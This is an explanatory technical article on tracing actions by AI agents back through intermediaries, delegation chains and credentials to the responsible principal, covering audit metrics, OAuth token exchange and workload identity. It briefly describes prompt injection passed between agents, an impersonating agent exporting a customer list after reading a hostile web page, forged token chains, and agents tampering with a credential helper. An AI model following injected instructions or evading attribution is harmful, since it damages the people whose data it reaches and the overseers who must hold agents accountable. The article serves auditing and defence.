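# Attributing actions to the right agent when AI systems act through intermediaries

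## What there is to attribute when an agent acts through others

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a query, sending a message or paying a bill, and other software carries them out. Attribution means tracing an action back to the agent that chose it and to the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acted. With one agent and one tool, this is mostly a matter of keeping records. It gets harder once the agent acts through an intermediary, which can be anything between the agent and the system where the action takes effect, such as a tool, a proxy server, another agent or an account that several agents share. The log then often records the intermediary's name instead of the agent's.

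*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which agent A hands a task to agent B. B invokes a skill, a package of instructions and code that a third party wrote and that agents can load when they need it. The skill calls an outside service, which returns sensitive data. The audit log records B's call to the service but contains nothing about A, which started the task, and nothing to show that the skill was chosen during the run. An investigator who reads this log will identify B and may well look no further.

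A is an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task and hands parts of it to other agents, and B is its subagent. Agents often reach their tools through a protocol such as MCP (the Model Context Protocol), a common format for asking a server what tools it offers and then calling them. A service typically allows a call because the caller presents an access token, a string that the service accepts as proof of certain permissions. Prompt injection is text planted in a web page, document or tool result that a model reads as content and then follows as an instruction. The principal is the person, organisation or service on whose authority the agents act, and the delegation chain is the sequence of grants from the principal through A to B.

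These situations can arise with ordinary consumer products. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened Dots, its proactive personal agents, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Dots can sign in to websites with the user's password manager, according to Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*. If the account is the user's, the website's log will show the user. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* describes a related feature, the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, which keeps its signed-in session on a computer at OpenAI. A site might therefore record a customer's name next to a network address that isn't the customer's, which would hint that software was involved but reveal little else. Ortiz also reports that OpenAI plans to give each Dot its own email address. If outgoing mail uses that address, at least that kind of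 action will carry the agent's own name.

### Six questions inside "who did it"

Logs are most useful for identifying which component executed the call, though even this takes some care. Nian and colleagues treat B as the executor because it issued the final call. One could argue that the executor was the skill, whose code produced the request. If the skill runs inside B's process and uses B's token, the service cannot distinguish between them.

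It is harder to tell which agent chose the action. If B picked the skill, B chose the action. But A may have sent an instruction so specific that B had nothing left to choose. A list of calls looks the same in both cases, so an investigator needs a record of what B received and what B produced in reply.

We can also attribute the instruction to its source, which here was A. A log could show this directly if B's entry included a reference to A's request, but in this case it doesn't.

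Attribution includes working out whose authority an action used. Logs tend to record which credential the caller presented, and if several agents share that credential, it only narrows down the candidates. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes a worse case, in which a subagent's tool has broader permissions than the agent that called the subagent. The call succeeds because the tool checks the subagent's own credentials, so the log shows a valid authorisation that the calling agent never had to give.

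An action can also be attributed to the content that steered the agent's choice. Besanson gives the standard example of prompt injection across agents, in which a worker retrieves a document containing hostile instructions, its reply passes them up, and the orchestrator acts on them. The executor, instruction and authority may all be legitimate, even though the idea for the action came from whoever wrote the document. Tracing this influence requires a log that includes the texts. Even then, the log can establish only that the model received the hostile passage, not that the passage changed its choice.

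The last thing to establish is the operator, the person or organisation that runs an agent or a set of accounts. One company may run both A and B, while a stranger wrote the skill and a second company runs the service. The operator's identity can usually be found in account registrations, contracts and deployment records, outside the run's own log.

An ordinary log records the executor directly, indicates the authority only by proxy, and covers the other questions only if somebody arranged for that in advance. Better engineering of the log doesn't necessarily fix this. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a firewall their group built, which intercepts each tool call before it runs and keeps a signed record of the tool's name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision. They still rate it as only partial on attribution, because its traces capture the immediate executor and the session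 but not the full chain above them. That rating seems credible because they are describing a limitation of their own tool.

### Five levels of name

Suppose the log does name an agent. It is worth asking what the name is a name of, and Dots make a convenient example.

The model is the trained network. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* reports that Dots ran on GPT-6 Astra at their launch in September, each with its own cloud computer. "GPT-6 Astra did it" was then true of anything any Dot did, so it didn't identify which Dot had acted. The software is the program around the model, which supplies tools and memory and has its own version numbers. The configuration consists of the instructions, permissions, connected accounts and perhaps a name that a particular user or company has set up. In *OpenAI’s Dots*, Voorhees called his Dot "Puck", a name that is part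 of its configuration. An instance is one running copy, such as the process at work on Puck's cloud computer at a given moment. A session is one bounded stretch of activity, such as a single login to a single website.

Mistakes come from reading a name at the wrong level. If a company runs ten copies of agent B from one configuration, a log entry reading "B" cannot show which copy acted. A session number may be unique but still not identify an instance unless another record links the two. The right level depends on the purpose. Someone who has to stop a misbehaving agent needs to identify the instance, whereas a vendor looking for a defect needs the model and software version and may not need to know which copy misbehaved.

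### The SARC attribution tuple

SARC, the architecture that Besanson proposes, turns an organisation's rules into checks that run while an agent works. Every entry in its trace (the record of one connected run) must carry an attribution tuple:

$$\alpha = \langle \mathbf{P}, \text{planner}, \text{executor}, \text{tool}, \text{auth}, C_{\text{eval}} \rangle$$

Filling it in for the opening case requires a few invented facts. In this example, the user may read customer and order records, A may read customer records and send mail, and B may read customer and payroll records. B picked the skill, and no rule was in force for the call.

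| Field | What it holds | Opening case | In the case's log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | Call chain, from the originating principal down through each agent | User, A, B | Only B |
| planner | Agent that selected the action | B | No |
| executor | Agent that issued the tool invocation | B | Yes |
| tool | Specific tool called | The third-party skill | No, only the outside service |
| auth | Permissions common to the whole chain at that moment | Read customer records | No |
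| C_eval | Rules actually checked for this call, with outcomes | None | No |

The planner and executor fields contain the same agent here. They differ when an orchestrator decides the exact call and a worker only issues it. In that case, anyone who assigns blame based on the executor field in the log will blame the wrong agent.

The auth field does more work than it might seem to. Besanson defines the authority at depth $k$ of the chain as an intersection:

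$$\text{auth}_k = \bigcap_{i=0}^{k} \text{authority}(p_i)$$

Each further agent can narrow the permissions but never widen them. If the sensitive data in the case turn out to be payroll records, B's own credential permits the call but the intersection does not, so the tuple exposes a problem that would not show up in the service's log. Omitting an agent from the chain leaves the computed authority the same or increases it, so gaps tend to make actions look better authorised than they were. If A and the user were missing from the record, for example, the payroll access would look legitimate.

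The tuple does not cover all six questions. It has no field for the operator or for the content that steered the choice, though SARC handles that content separately by tagging imported material with its source. The single tool field also does not easily accommodate a case with both a skill and a service. Since SARC keeps its trace as a tree, the natural fix would be to record the skill's call to the service as a child of B's call to the skill.

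The tree also matters because of what Besanson calls "attribution dilution" in deep chains, where each action has a name attached but the link to the original principal becomes opaque after several hops. To prevent this, an orchestrator must keep each worker's full tuple. A summary like "the agent decided X" doesn't show whether the agent made the decision by itself or somebody delegated it.

There is little evidence so far that this would work in practice. Besanson ran SARC on a synthetic procurement task with 50 random seeds, and a checking program found no structural discrepancies in the traces. Connecting SARC to frameworks for building agents, such as LangGraph or AutoGen, remains future work.

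### Attribution completeness and chain depth

How much of the chain does a given log preserve? Nian and colleagues define two measures. For each relevant action $s$, let $\rho(s)$ be the true chain, written from the executor back to the principal, and let $\hat\rho(s)$ be the longest unbroken stretch of it, starting at the executor, that the record lets one recover. With $N$ relevant actions, attribution completeness (AC) is the share of actions whose whole chain is recoverable, and attribution chain depth (ACD) is the average length recovered:

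$$AC = \frac{|\{s : |\hat\rho(s)| = |\rho(s)|\}|}{N} \qquad ACD = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s} |\hat\rho(s)|$$

Here is an invented log of ten actions. U is the user, A is the orchestrator, B is A's subagent, and C is a subagent that B started.

| Action | True chain | Names in the log | Depth recovered | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read calendar | A, U | A, U | 2 | Yes |
| 2. Send mail | A, U | A, U | 2 | Yes |
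| 3. Query customer database | B, A, U | B, A, U | 3 | Yes |
| 4. Call outside service | B, A, U | B | 1 | No |
| 5. Call outside service again | B, A, U | B | 1 | No |
| 6. Write file | B, A, U | B, U | 1 | No |
| 7. Run report | C, B, A, U | C, B | 2 | No |
| 8. Delete record | C, B, A, U | C, B, A, U | 4 | Yes |
| 9. Post to web service | C, B, A, U | Shared account only | 0 | No |
| 10. Make payment | A, U | No entry | 0 | No |

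Four of the ten chains are complete, so AC is 0.4. The recovered depths add up to 16, so ACD is 1.6, compared with a true average depth of 3.0. A log that correctly recorded only the executor of each action would have an ACD of 1.0 and an AC of 0.

Action 10 counts even though the log has no entry for it. Counting it is right, but it means nobody can compute these scores from the log alone, without an independent list of what happened. Leaving out the missing payment would raise AC to 0.44.

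The definition is harsh in cases like Action 6. The log includes the user's name, often what an investigator most wants, but the user doesn't count toward the score because the chain breaks at A. Scores also depend on what counts as a link. In Action 4, the opening case, the depth is 1 out of 3 if B is the executor. If the skill counts as a separate component, the true chain is skill, B, A, user. The first link is then missing from the log, and the depth falls to 0 out of 4. Two auditors could in good faith report different figures for the same file, so anyone quoting an AC should state which components count.

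A system with longer chains can recover more links and still fail to identify the principal every time, so Nian and colleagues use depth (ACD) only as a diagnostic. Their definition of an auditable system requires a minimum AC, but they give no guidance on what that minimum should be.

Besanson also uses "attribution completeness" for a pass-or-fail check on a single entry that requires the tuple to resolve to a non-empty chain of principal and agents whose shared authority is also non-empty. An entry for action 6 with the chain "U, B" could pass that check even though A is missing. From here on, the term means the share of actions with a fully recovered chain.

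### Factual attribution and legal liability

A finding such as "B executed the call, on A's instruction, under the user's authority" is a claim of fact. Even a complete chain of such facts doesn't establish who has to answer for the result.

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines causal contribution and responsibility separately. A party's causal contribution is the difference its decisions made to the probability of the harm. The party is responsible only if it was also in a position to foresee the harm, judged by what a reasonably informed actor in that role would have anticipated. On this account, the skill's author in the opening case might have contributed causally and still bear no individual responsibility, if nobody in that position could have expected the skill to reach sensitive data.

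Hu and colleagues' scheme also needs a list of who developed, deployed or maintained each component. In an example with a web-browsing agent, they trace a misdirected search query to the skill's developer, who failed to limit retrieval, and a detour to an outside search engine to the platform operator, who failed to restrict navigation. The execution record contains the query and the detour, but Hu and colleagues themselves judged that the developer and the operator had those duties. A court that had the contracts might judge differently.

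Besanson sets a similar limit on SARC, which does not certify legal compliance, because a system's traces can show that it followed its rules even when those rules are based on a misreading of the law. Liability can also be easier to establish than the facts. If an operator is liable for all its agents, a claimant may never need to find out which of ten copies of B made the call.

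## Checking whether the logs can answer the question

Before working out who was behind an action, an investigator should check whether the surviving records contain enough information to tell. Different histories can leave identical logs, and in that case no amount of further study of the logs will show which history is true. An investigator who hasn't checked for this may report the first plausible history they find.

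Mishra and Sharad (June 2026) proved a result of this kind about delegations, the grants of authority under which agents act. It applies when an agent was doing more than one job for the same user, even if the log names the right user and agent.

### The non-identifiability proposition

The investigator can see a set of recorded events, $E$, and a causal relation, $R_{\text{causal}} \subseteq E \times E$, which links pairs of events where one led to the other. These links usually come from a trace, which consists of spans (timed operations) that refer back to the spans that started them. Every event has attributes, such as its actor, action, resource, outcome and time.

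The investigator can't see $R_{\text{auth}} \subseteq D \times E$, the relation that assigns events to the delegations in the set $D$. Write $L$ for everything the investigator can see: the events, their causal links and their attributes. Mishra and Sharad treat ordinary logging as a function $F$ that keeps $L$ and discards the assignment:

$$F(L, D, R_{\text{auth}}) = L$$

The proof shows that $R_{\text{auth}}$ is not identifiable, because different assignments can produce the same log. For any log with at least two events, suppose that two delegations were active. One assignment gives some of the events to the first delegation and the rest to the second, and another divides them differently. The assignments differ on at least one event, but changing the assignment changes none of the events, causal links or attributes. The log is therefore the same for both and can't show which is correct.

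In a log of exactly two events, the only alternative is to swap them. Each event still has its own delegation, and the only doubt is which grant covered which event. With three or more events, there is also doubt about which events share a delegation.

### Counting the candidates

In an example from Mishra and Sharad, one user's agent read a document, searched a Slack channel, read a second document, posted a draft summary to Slack and wrote a report, all within a short time. Each of these five events had its own trace. Suppose the agent then shared the report with an outside address, producing a sixth event with its own trace. Grouping the six events by time window would give one task, grouping by tool would give two, and grouping by trace would give six.

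Suppose also that the user had made two delegations and that each accounts for at least one event. Each event could belong to either, which gives $2^6 = 64$ assignments, and two of these leave a delegation empty. That leaves 62. (If the number of delegations were unknown, there would be 203 ways to group the events, before even asking which grant each group came under.)

Each row below adds one piece of evidence to the original log.

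| Evidence added | Calculation | Assignments left |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2^6 - 2$ | 62 |
| Signatures showing that nobody altered the entries | $2^6 - 2$ | 62 |
| Events 1 and 3 had different delegations | $2 \times 2^4$ | 32 |
| Event 4 came under delegation 1 | $2^5 - 1$ | 31 |
| Events 1 and 3 shared a delegation | $2^5 - 2$ | 30 |
| Delegation 2 covered documents only | $2^4 - 1$ | 15 |
| Delegation 2 began after event 3 | $2^3 - 1$ | 7 |

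If a link makes it certain that two events belong to the same agent, they can be assigned together, which leaves five things to assign instead of six. A second link, say between events 3 and 5, would cut the number of possible attributions to 14. A third between events 1 and 5 would add nothing, since it follows from the other two.

Evidence is useless here if it would look the same under every assignment. Signatures, more precise timestamps, and repeated confirmation that the same user and agent were involved may be valuable for other reasons, but they don't distinguish between the user's two jobs.

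The strongest evidence in the table is about the delegations themselves, and it needs care. Whether delegation 2 began after event 3 may depend on comparing two clocks. In *SoK*, a review of how intrusion detectors handle time, Heinzl and Nissl (2026) point out that timestamps guarantee an order only if they differ by more than the sum of the clocks' possible errors. If the delegation seems to have begun two seconds after event 3 and each clock could be wrong by 1.5 seconds, the investigator can't justify using the 7. The limit on scope is reliable evidence only to the extent that it was enforced. In Besanson's example, a subagent's tool had broader permissions than its caller, so a call could succeed outside the caller's authority.

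If both pieces of evidence hold up, three assignments remain. All three put the Slack post under delegation 1. They differ on the outside share, which two of them put under delegation 2. That doesn't make delegation 2 twice as likely, because we have no reason to think the three are equally probable. But all 62 original assignments already attributed the share to the same user. We can therefore answer a question without narrowing the assignments to one, as long as all the remaining ones give the same answer.

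### Why a trace or session is not a delegation

Events in the same trace often run under the same authority, but not always. A trace records which events led to which, and authority can change along the way. Suppose an agent preparing a report asks for permission to buy a dataset, and the user agrees. The purchase belongs to the same causal chain as the report, but it happens under a new grant. Work under one delegation can also be spread across several traces if it uses tools that don't pass trace identifiers to each other.

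Ordinary software already has this problem. Dang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Backstitch*, studied the microservices behind a large video platform and found that 673 of 1,133 services had at least one place where work continued but lost its link to the original request. They also inspected 1,088 calls with no visible parent. Only 15.6% were parts of a request that had lost their context, while 53.3% either had no user request behind them or were detached on purpose, and most of the rest were configuration problems. An investigator who assumed that every such call came from a broken link would usually have been wrong. Some work, such as a batch that serves several requests at once, has no single parent, so Dang and colleagues treat causality and attribution as separate questions when they repair a broken link.

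A session or task identifier doesn't solve the problem either. If an orchestrator starts a subagent in a new session, one delegation has two session numbers, and neither number shows that the sessions are related. Retries can split a job in the same way. One session can also cover several unrelated jobs, since a user may keep the same chat open all day. A session number would work if the system opened exactly one session per delegation and passed the number on to every subagent, but that would make it a delegation identifier.

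Better tracing software can recover missing causal links. *CrossTrace* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) matched incoming requests to the outgoing calls they caused using only delays and a known order of calls. In tests on a hotel-booking benchmark, it got 98% right with 250 to 500 simultaneous requests and roughly 88–90% with more than 1,000. Choosing the closest call in time did much worse as the load rose. An earlier system, *TraceWeaver* (Ashok, Harsh and colleagues, 2024), reached about 90%, including on data from a production system. But these systems reconstruct $R_{\text{causal}}$, and even a perfect $R_{\text{causal}}$ would leave 62 assignments in the example unless the investigator also had a rule connecting traces to delegations.

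Researchers in process mining, who reconstruct business processes from event logs, have long faced a similar problem when events lack a case number. *Event-Case Correlation for Process Mining using Probabilistic Optimization* (Bayomie, Di Ciccio and Mendling, 2022) reviews existing methods and finds that most need extra input, such as a model of the process or rules about which attributes must match. Methods that use only event names assume that the process never loops, and one of them works poorly when many cases overlap. Agents retry steps and run several jobs at once, so these assumptions are hard to defend for agent logs.

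### Testing the usual methods

Mishra and Sharad also ran an experiment to see how badly the usual methods fail. They generated synthetic logs for 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, with 20 to 500 events per delegation. Between 10% and 40% of users had overlapping delegations, and 60–80% of events carried a trace identifier. They simulated three workflows, with 3,000 runs of each:

- In the cross-system workflow, an agent reads from several tools in parallel and then combines the results.
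- In the multi-agent workflow, agents start other agents and pass authority on to them.
- In the trial-and-error workflow, an agent retries failed steps and backtracks.

Mishra and Sharad compared three ways of recovering the delegations. The trace-only method groups events by trace identifier, or by session or task identifier if the trace identifier is missing. The time-window method groups events that occur within 5 seconds, 30 seconds or 2 minutes of each other, whichever works best. The hybrid method starts from traces and sessions and merges them using the time window, user, agent instance and tool. They consider the hybrid method close to what security teams do now.

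Ambiguity is meant to be the number of groupings consistent with the log, so 1 is ideal. Recall is the share of a delegation's true events that the method recovers. The table gives medians, with the 95th percentile for ambiguity and the 5th percentile for recall in brackets.

| Workflow | Measure | Trace only | Time window | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-system | Ambiguity | 1 (2) | 169 (314) | 1,543 (1,543) |
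| Cross-system | Recall | 0.06 (0.03) | 1 (0.79) | 1 (1) |
| Multi-agent | Ambiguity | 1 (1) | 10,856 (12,379) | 107,718 (107,718) |
| Multi-agent | Recall | 1 (0.50) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Trial-and-error | Ambiguity | 1 (2) | 130 (236) | 1,107 (1,107) |
| Trial-and-error | Recall | 0.04 (0.03) | 1 (0.68) | 1 (1) |

These figures come from the tables in Mishra and Sharad's paper, which differ from its text. The tables list both the ambiguity of 10,856 and the recall of 0.79 under the time window, while the text reports the ambiguity for the trace-only method and the recall for the hybrid. The tables seem more likely to be right about the ambiguity figure, because every delegation in the multi-agent workflow produced one connected trace, which should have made attribution easy for the trace-only method.

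Mishra and Sharad's third measure, divergence, is the number of causally separate pieces that a delegation spans. The median was 35 in the cross-system workflow, 55 in the trial-and-error workflow and 1 in the multi-agent workflow. These counts explain most of the trace-only results. If the method recovers only one of a delegation's 35 pieces, it will miss nearly everything, but its ambiguity will still be 1 because it produces a single grouping. Mishra and Sharad attribute the good trace-only recall in the multi-agent workflow to coincidence in the setup.

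The other two methods look much better on recall, but recall doesn't penalise over-merging, which means joining records that should be separate. A method that put every event in the log into one group would have a recall of 1 for every delegation. None of the three measures directly detects over-merging, so the hybrid's perfect recall is weak evidence that it works.

The ambiguity figures are also hard to interpret. If they counted every grouping consistent with a log, they wouldn't depend on the grouping method, and they would be far larger, since even 20 events can be divided into two groups in 524,287 ways. They presumably count something narrower, and are best read as a rough indication that time windows leave much of the grouping undecided.

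### How much the result shows

It is close to true by definition that the observations don't reveal the delegation, because we define them as everything except the delegation and allow the attributes to be unrelated to it. Whether a particular log fits that description is an empirical question. If each delegation got its own access token and the service logged which token it received, the log fits badly, and the investigator can use the token to identify the delegation. Weaker clues, such as a customer's name that appears in only one of the two jobs, may make some assignments more likely than others without ruling any out. Investigators can weigh such clues with probabilistic record matching.

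There is some reason to think that logs often can't answer the question. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026) is a proposal for a working group on this problem at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It describes existing logs, tracing systems and authorisation frameworks as lacking interoperable support for correlating delegation chains. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls the result the "attribution gap", meaning authenticated calls that nobody can tie to a task a human authorised. Neither document measures how often this happens.

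The experiment shows that trace-only grouping can miss over 90% of a delegation's events, but not that it usually does. Mishra and Sharad chose the rates of overlap, retries and spawning to stress the methods, and they don't present them as typical. They also ran a small deployment with real tool calls, but used it to measure overhead, not reconstruction accuracy.

We should be even more sceptical of the perfect score for the paper's own scheme, in which a gateway (a component between agents and tools) attaches a delegation identifier to every call it handles. The experiment also recorded the true delegations at the gateway, so the scheme was bound to match them and achieve a recall of 1. That figure applies only to the events the gateway covered. The synthetic gateway covered about 80% of calls, so recall over all events would have been correspondingly lower.

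Real coverage can be much worse. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Messy Middle*, monitored coding agents for 93 days and found that their gateway had recorded only 91 of 6,775 requests. The other 98.7% used subscription logins, which bypassed it. This was one small deployment, and the gateway handled requests to models, not tools, so the percentage may not carry over. But it shows that a log of "all covered events" can miss most requests. Combining sources is also difficult because their records can disagree. In a separate test of 60 requests, the gateway recorded a MiniMax model each time, while the agent's transcript recorded a Claude model, because the gateway had substituted one for the other. Hou and colleagues match the two sources by time, model name and token count, but haven't measured how often the matches are wrong.

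The proposition also takes the set of events as given, although some events may be missing from every log. Tamper-evident logs don't reveal these events, because an entry that was never written leaves no gap in the chain. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, estimated the number of missing actions from the overlap between several incomplete logs, much as ecologists estimate an animal population from repeated captures. The 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs (another 23 runs had integrity problems). Without a record of the system's final state, it did so in only 10. The results also depended heavily on matching. In one simulated environment, the intervals contained the true number 95% of the time with exact identifiers, but only 40% of the time when records were matched by what the action did. Even a good estimate would not identify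 which agents took the missing actions.

### Going on, asking for more, or stopping

Evidence missing from the available logs often exists elsewhere. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) notes that an agent's vendor keeps detailed logs linked to accounts, while the affected party sees only the agent's outward behaviour and has no efficient way to point the vendor to the right session. Exact times, request identifiers and message contents are therefore worth preserving, even if they can't settle the question by themselves.

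Some evidence was never stored. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the OpenClaw agent, found that the agent doesn't keep the exact context that its model received. The study therefore includes an "indeterminate" category for actions, in addition to categories for actions that the user instructed, that the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, and that the agent began by itself. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) had already let each statement about a log be true, false or unknown, so that a missing entry didn't automatically count as evidence that nothing happened.

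Logs can be informative even when they can't fully answer the question. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) examines an incident in which agents from an OpenAI evaluation wrote to a public wiki. There were 3,103 user names and 14,277 network addresses, but neither number was a count of agents. Lütje used a random date given to each evaluation episode to estimate that there were about 876 episodes, with a plausible range of 800 to 1,400, but said that the number of physical containers could not be determined. The study also separates server records from the agents' own reports, and both from Lütje's models and interpretations.

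For a particular case, the decision comes down to a few checks:

1. Write down the exact question. "Which user?" may have an answer when "which of the user's delegations?" does not.
2. Look for a trustworthy field that would differ between the possible answers, such as a token that belongs to one delegation or an approval that names the call. If the action has one, go on.
3. If there is no such field, list the explanations that fit the records, including ones that involve missing events. Go on if they all give the same answer.
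4. If they disagree, work out which record would separate them and who might hold it. Ask for it before it is deleted.
5. If nobody has that record, report the remaining candidates, along with any assumption that would narrow them down. Don't pick the candidate with the closest timestamp just to have a name.

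## Giving each agent a credential that names it and its principal

Much of the guesswork described in the previous section would be unnecessary if each call carried a credential naming both the agent and the person it was working for. The main standard for such credentials is nearly seven years old, but many agents still use the user's own token or an account that several programs share.

### Impersonation and delegation

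The OAuth standard lets people give an application access to an account without handing over their password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an extension by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. An agent that impersonates its user presents a token that identifies only the user, so the service can't tell the agent from the user. With delegation, the token identifies both the agent and the user whose rights the agent is using.

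Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a blog post on agent security, describes how impersonation hampers an investigation. In its example, an agent using an employee's token reads a web page with hostile instructions and exports a customer list at two in the morning. The logs show an employee with the right permissions running an export, and no field indicates that software did it. The company can't block the agent without also blocking the employee, because they share a credential.

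A shared service account identifies neither the user nor the agent, though it doesn't attribute the action to the wrong person. The table shows what the outside service could log in the case from the first section, where a user's request went through agent A to agent B. The last column gives the depth of the chain the log preserves, counted in unbroken links from the executor.

| Credential that B presents | Names the service can log | Depth recovered |
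|---|---|---|
| The user's own token | user-417 | 0 of 3 |
| A shared service account | svc-agents | 0 of 3 |
| A token naming the user and the current agent | user-417, agent-b | 1 of 3 |
| A token that also names earlier agents | user-417, agent-b, agent-a | 3 of 3 |

The top row scores zero even though it names the right user, and the entry would look the same if the user had made the call by hand.

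Even with impersonation, there may be evidence outside the log. An OAuth token can carry a client identifier, which identifies the registered application that requested the token, and the authorization server that issued it may have kept a record of the request. An investigator whose log contains only users' names should ask for both.

### How token exchange builds a chain

In the opening case, token exchange could work like this:

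1. The user signs in, and the authorization server gives A a token that identifies the user.
2. A sends this back to the server as the "subject token", along with an "actor token" that proves A's own identity. The server checks both and issues a new token that names the user and A.
3. A passes the new token to B with the task. B sends it to the server along with its own actor token, and gets back a token for the outside service.

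The contents of B's token might be:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://records.example.com",
  "exp": 1796472060,
  "scope": "customers.read",
  "sub": "user-417",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-b",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-a" }
  }
}
```

Each entry is called a claim. The first four give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, the expiry time and the permissions. The top-level "sub" (subject) identifies the user. The outer "act" (actor) identifies the agent now using the token, and the "act" nested inside it identifies the previous agent. In a longer chain, the earliest agent is the most deeply nested.

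The actor token is optional. Without one, the exchange can only produce impersonation, and even with one, the server may issue a token that doesn't name both parties. A product can therefore support RFC 8693 without agents' names reaching the log. The names are also lost if the service logs only the top-level "sub", because a delegation token then leaves the same entry as impersonation.

When a service decides whether to allow a call, it must consider only the top-level claims and the current actor. Jones and colleagues call the earlier actors "informational only". Suppose the user and B may both read payroll records but A may not. The service can't refuse B's payroll request on the ground that A, which passed on the task, lacked permission. If the company wants permissions to narrow at each step of the chain, as Besanson's intersection rule requires, the authorization server has to issue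 B a token with a smaller scope.

The rule also makes the earlier names weaker evidence. No access decision depends on them, so an error in them doesn't make any calls fail and may go unnoticed until an investigation. The server's signature doesn't rule out such errors, because it shows only that the server issued the token. Darinor reports a flaw, disclosed to the IETF's OAuth group in February 2026, that could lead a server to combine tokens from two unrelated delegations and sign a chain that never existed. RFC 8693 leaves the details of checking tokens to whoever runs the server, but it defines a "may_act" claim, with which a user's token can name the party allowed to act for that user.

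An exchange doesn't create a lasting link between the old token and the new one, so revoking the user's original token doesn't necessarily revoke B's. If B's call succeeded after the user withdrew access, investigators can't conclude from that alone that somebody forged a token.

Even a complete and correct chain of names wouldn't distinguish the two jobs that one user gave the same agent in the previous section, because the names would be the same for both.

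### Workload identity and the drafts of 2026

A token that names B is only as reliable as the server's evidence that it was dealing with B. If B proves its identity with a fixed key, anyone who copies the key can pass as B. Workload identity replaces the key with a short-lived credential that the infrastructure issues to a running program (the "workload"). SPIFFE, an open standard for this, gives each workload a name that looks like a web address. The IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) group works on how workloads can identify themselves across different systems.

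The name may still not identify which copy of B acted, since ten copies can share one SPIFFE name. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed a similar confusion at the IETF's November meeting. People who use OAuth client identifiers have not always made clear whether they mean a piece of software or one instance of it.

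Most access tokens also work for whoever holds them. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, compares them to cash. So a log entry with B's name shows only that somebody presented B's token. The DPoP extension (RFC 9449) makes the caller prove that it also holds a matching cryptographic key, which makes a stolen token much less useful. In September 2026 the OAuth group discussed an alternative that uses signed web requests.

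Several drafts are meant to fill the gaps in RFC 8693. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent actors across several kinds of token, including transaction tokens, which are short-lived and carry the user's identity and the details of a request through an organisation's internal services. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for preserving and checking a chain over repeated exchanges. Darinor describes two more drafts, one of which adds a signed receipt at each step so that a chain pieced together from different delegations would fail verification.

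| Specification | What it adds to the record | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | User, current agent and optionally earlier agents | Proposed Standard, published January 2020 |
| SPIFFE | A name for each workload, with short-lived proof | In use |
| Transaction tokens | User and request details, carried through internal services | Still a draft in April 2026 |
| Actor profile (McGuinness) | Consistent actor claims and types of actor | Individual draft, expiry date 1 November 2026 |
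| Verifiable actor chains (Prasad and colleagues) | Rules for preserving, disclosing and checking the chain | Individual draft, expires 17 December 2026 |
| WIMSE credential delegation | Signed receipts leading back to the user's consent | First draft, as of September 2026 |
| Agent authentication (draft-klrc-aiagent-auth) | Agent in the client identifier, user in "sub" | First version, March 2026 |

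Anyone can submit an individual draft, and it expires after six months unless a new version replaces it. Flanagan points out that a proposal doesn't become a standard just because the OAuth group discusses it. Vendors haven't waited for a standard. According to Darinor, Microsoft's Entra Agent ID added a flow in 2026 that treats the agent as an actor separate from the user. Investigators will therefore probably find the same information under different field names, at least for now.

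### A coding agent in an AWS log

A company can start naming its agents without any of these drafts. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, built a demonstration for coding agents that run on engineers' laptops and use the engineers' access to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The aim was to make CloudTrail, the AWS audit log, show whether the engineer or the agent made a call.

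Detecting the agent is fairly easy because a coding agent sets environment variables, which are named values that a program can read, when it starts another program. Claude Code sets `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID`, Codex sets `CODEX_THREAD_ID` and Amp sets `AMP_THREAD_ID`. In the demonstration, a helper program that supplies credentials to the AWS command-line tool first checks for these variables.

It is harder to give a remote server a reason to trust the result, since an agent could tamper with the helper or send a false answer. Steele's solution uses App Attest, which Apple added to the Mac in macOS 27, to let the server verify cryptographically that a request came from an unmodified copy of the helper. The server then issues a token with claims about the user, the agent and the session. A new AWS feature, trusted identity propagation, copies those claims into CloudTrail. The helper also encrypts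 the credentials it stores on the laptop, so an agent can't just read ones the engineer obtained earlier.

Steele's sample record is for a harmless call that asks AWS which identity the caller is using. These are its most useful fields:

| Field | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| onBehalfOf: subject | aidan | The user |
| transactionContext: agent | amp | The agent software |
| transactionContext: agent_session | An Amp thread number | The conversation that led to the call |
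| transactionContext: device_serial | A serial number | The laptop |
| transactionContext: agent_evidence | env | Detection relied on environment variables |
| sessionIssuer: userName | agent-creds-demo | The role whose permissions the call used |
| userAgent | aws-cli/2.42.7 | The program that issued the call |
| eventName | GetCallerIdentity | The action |

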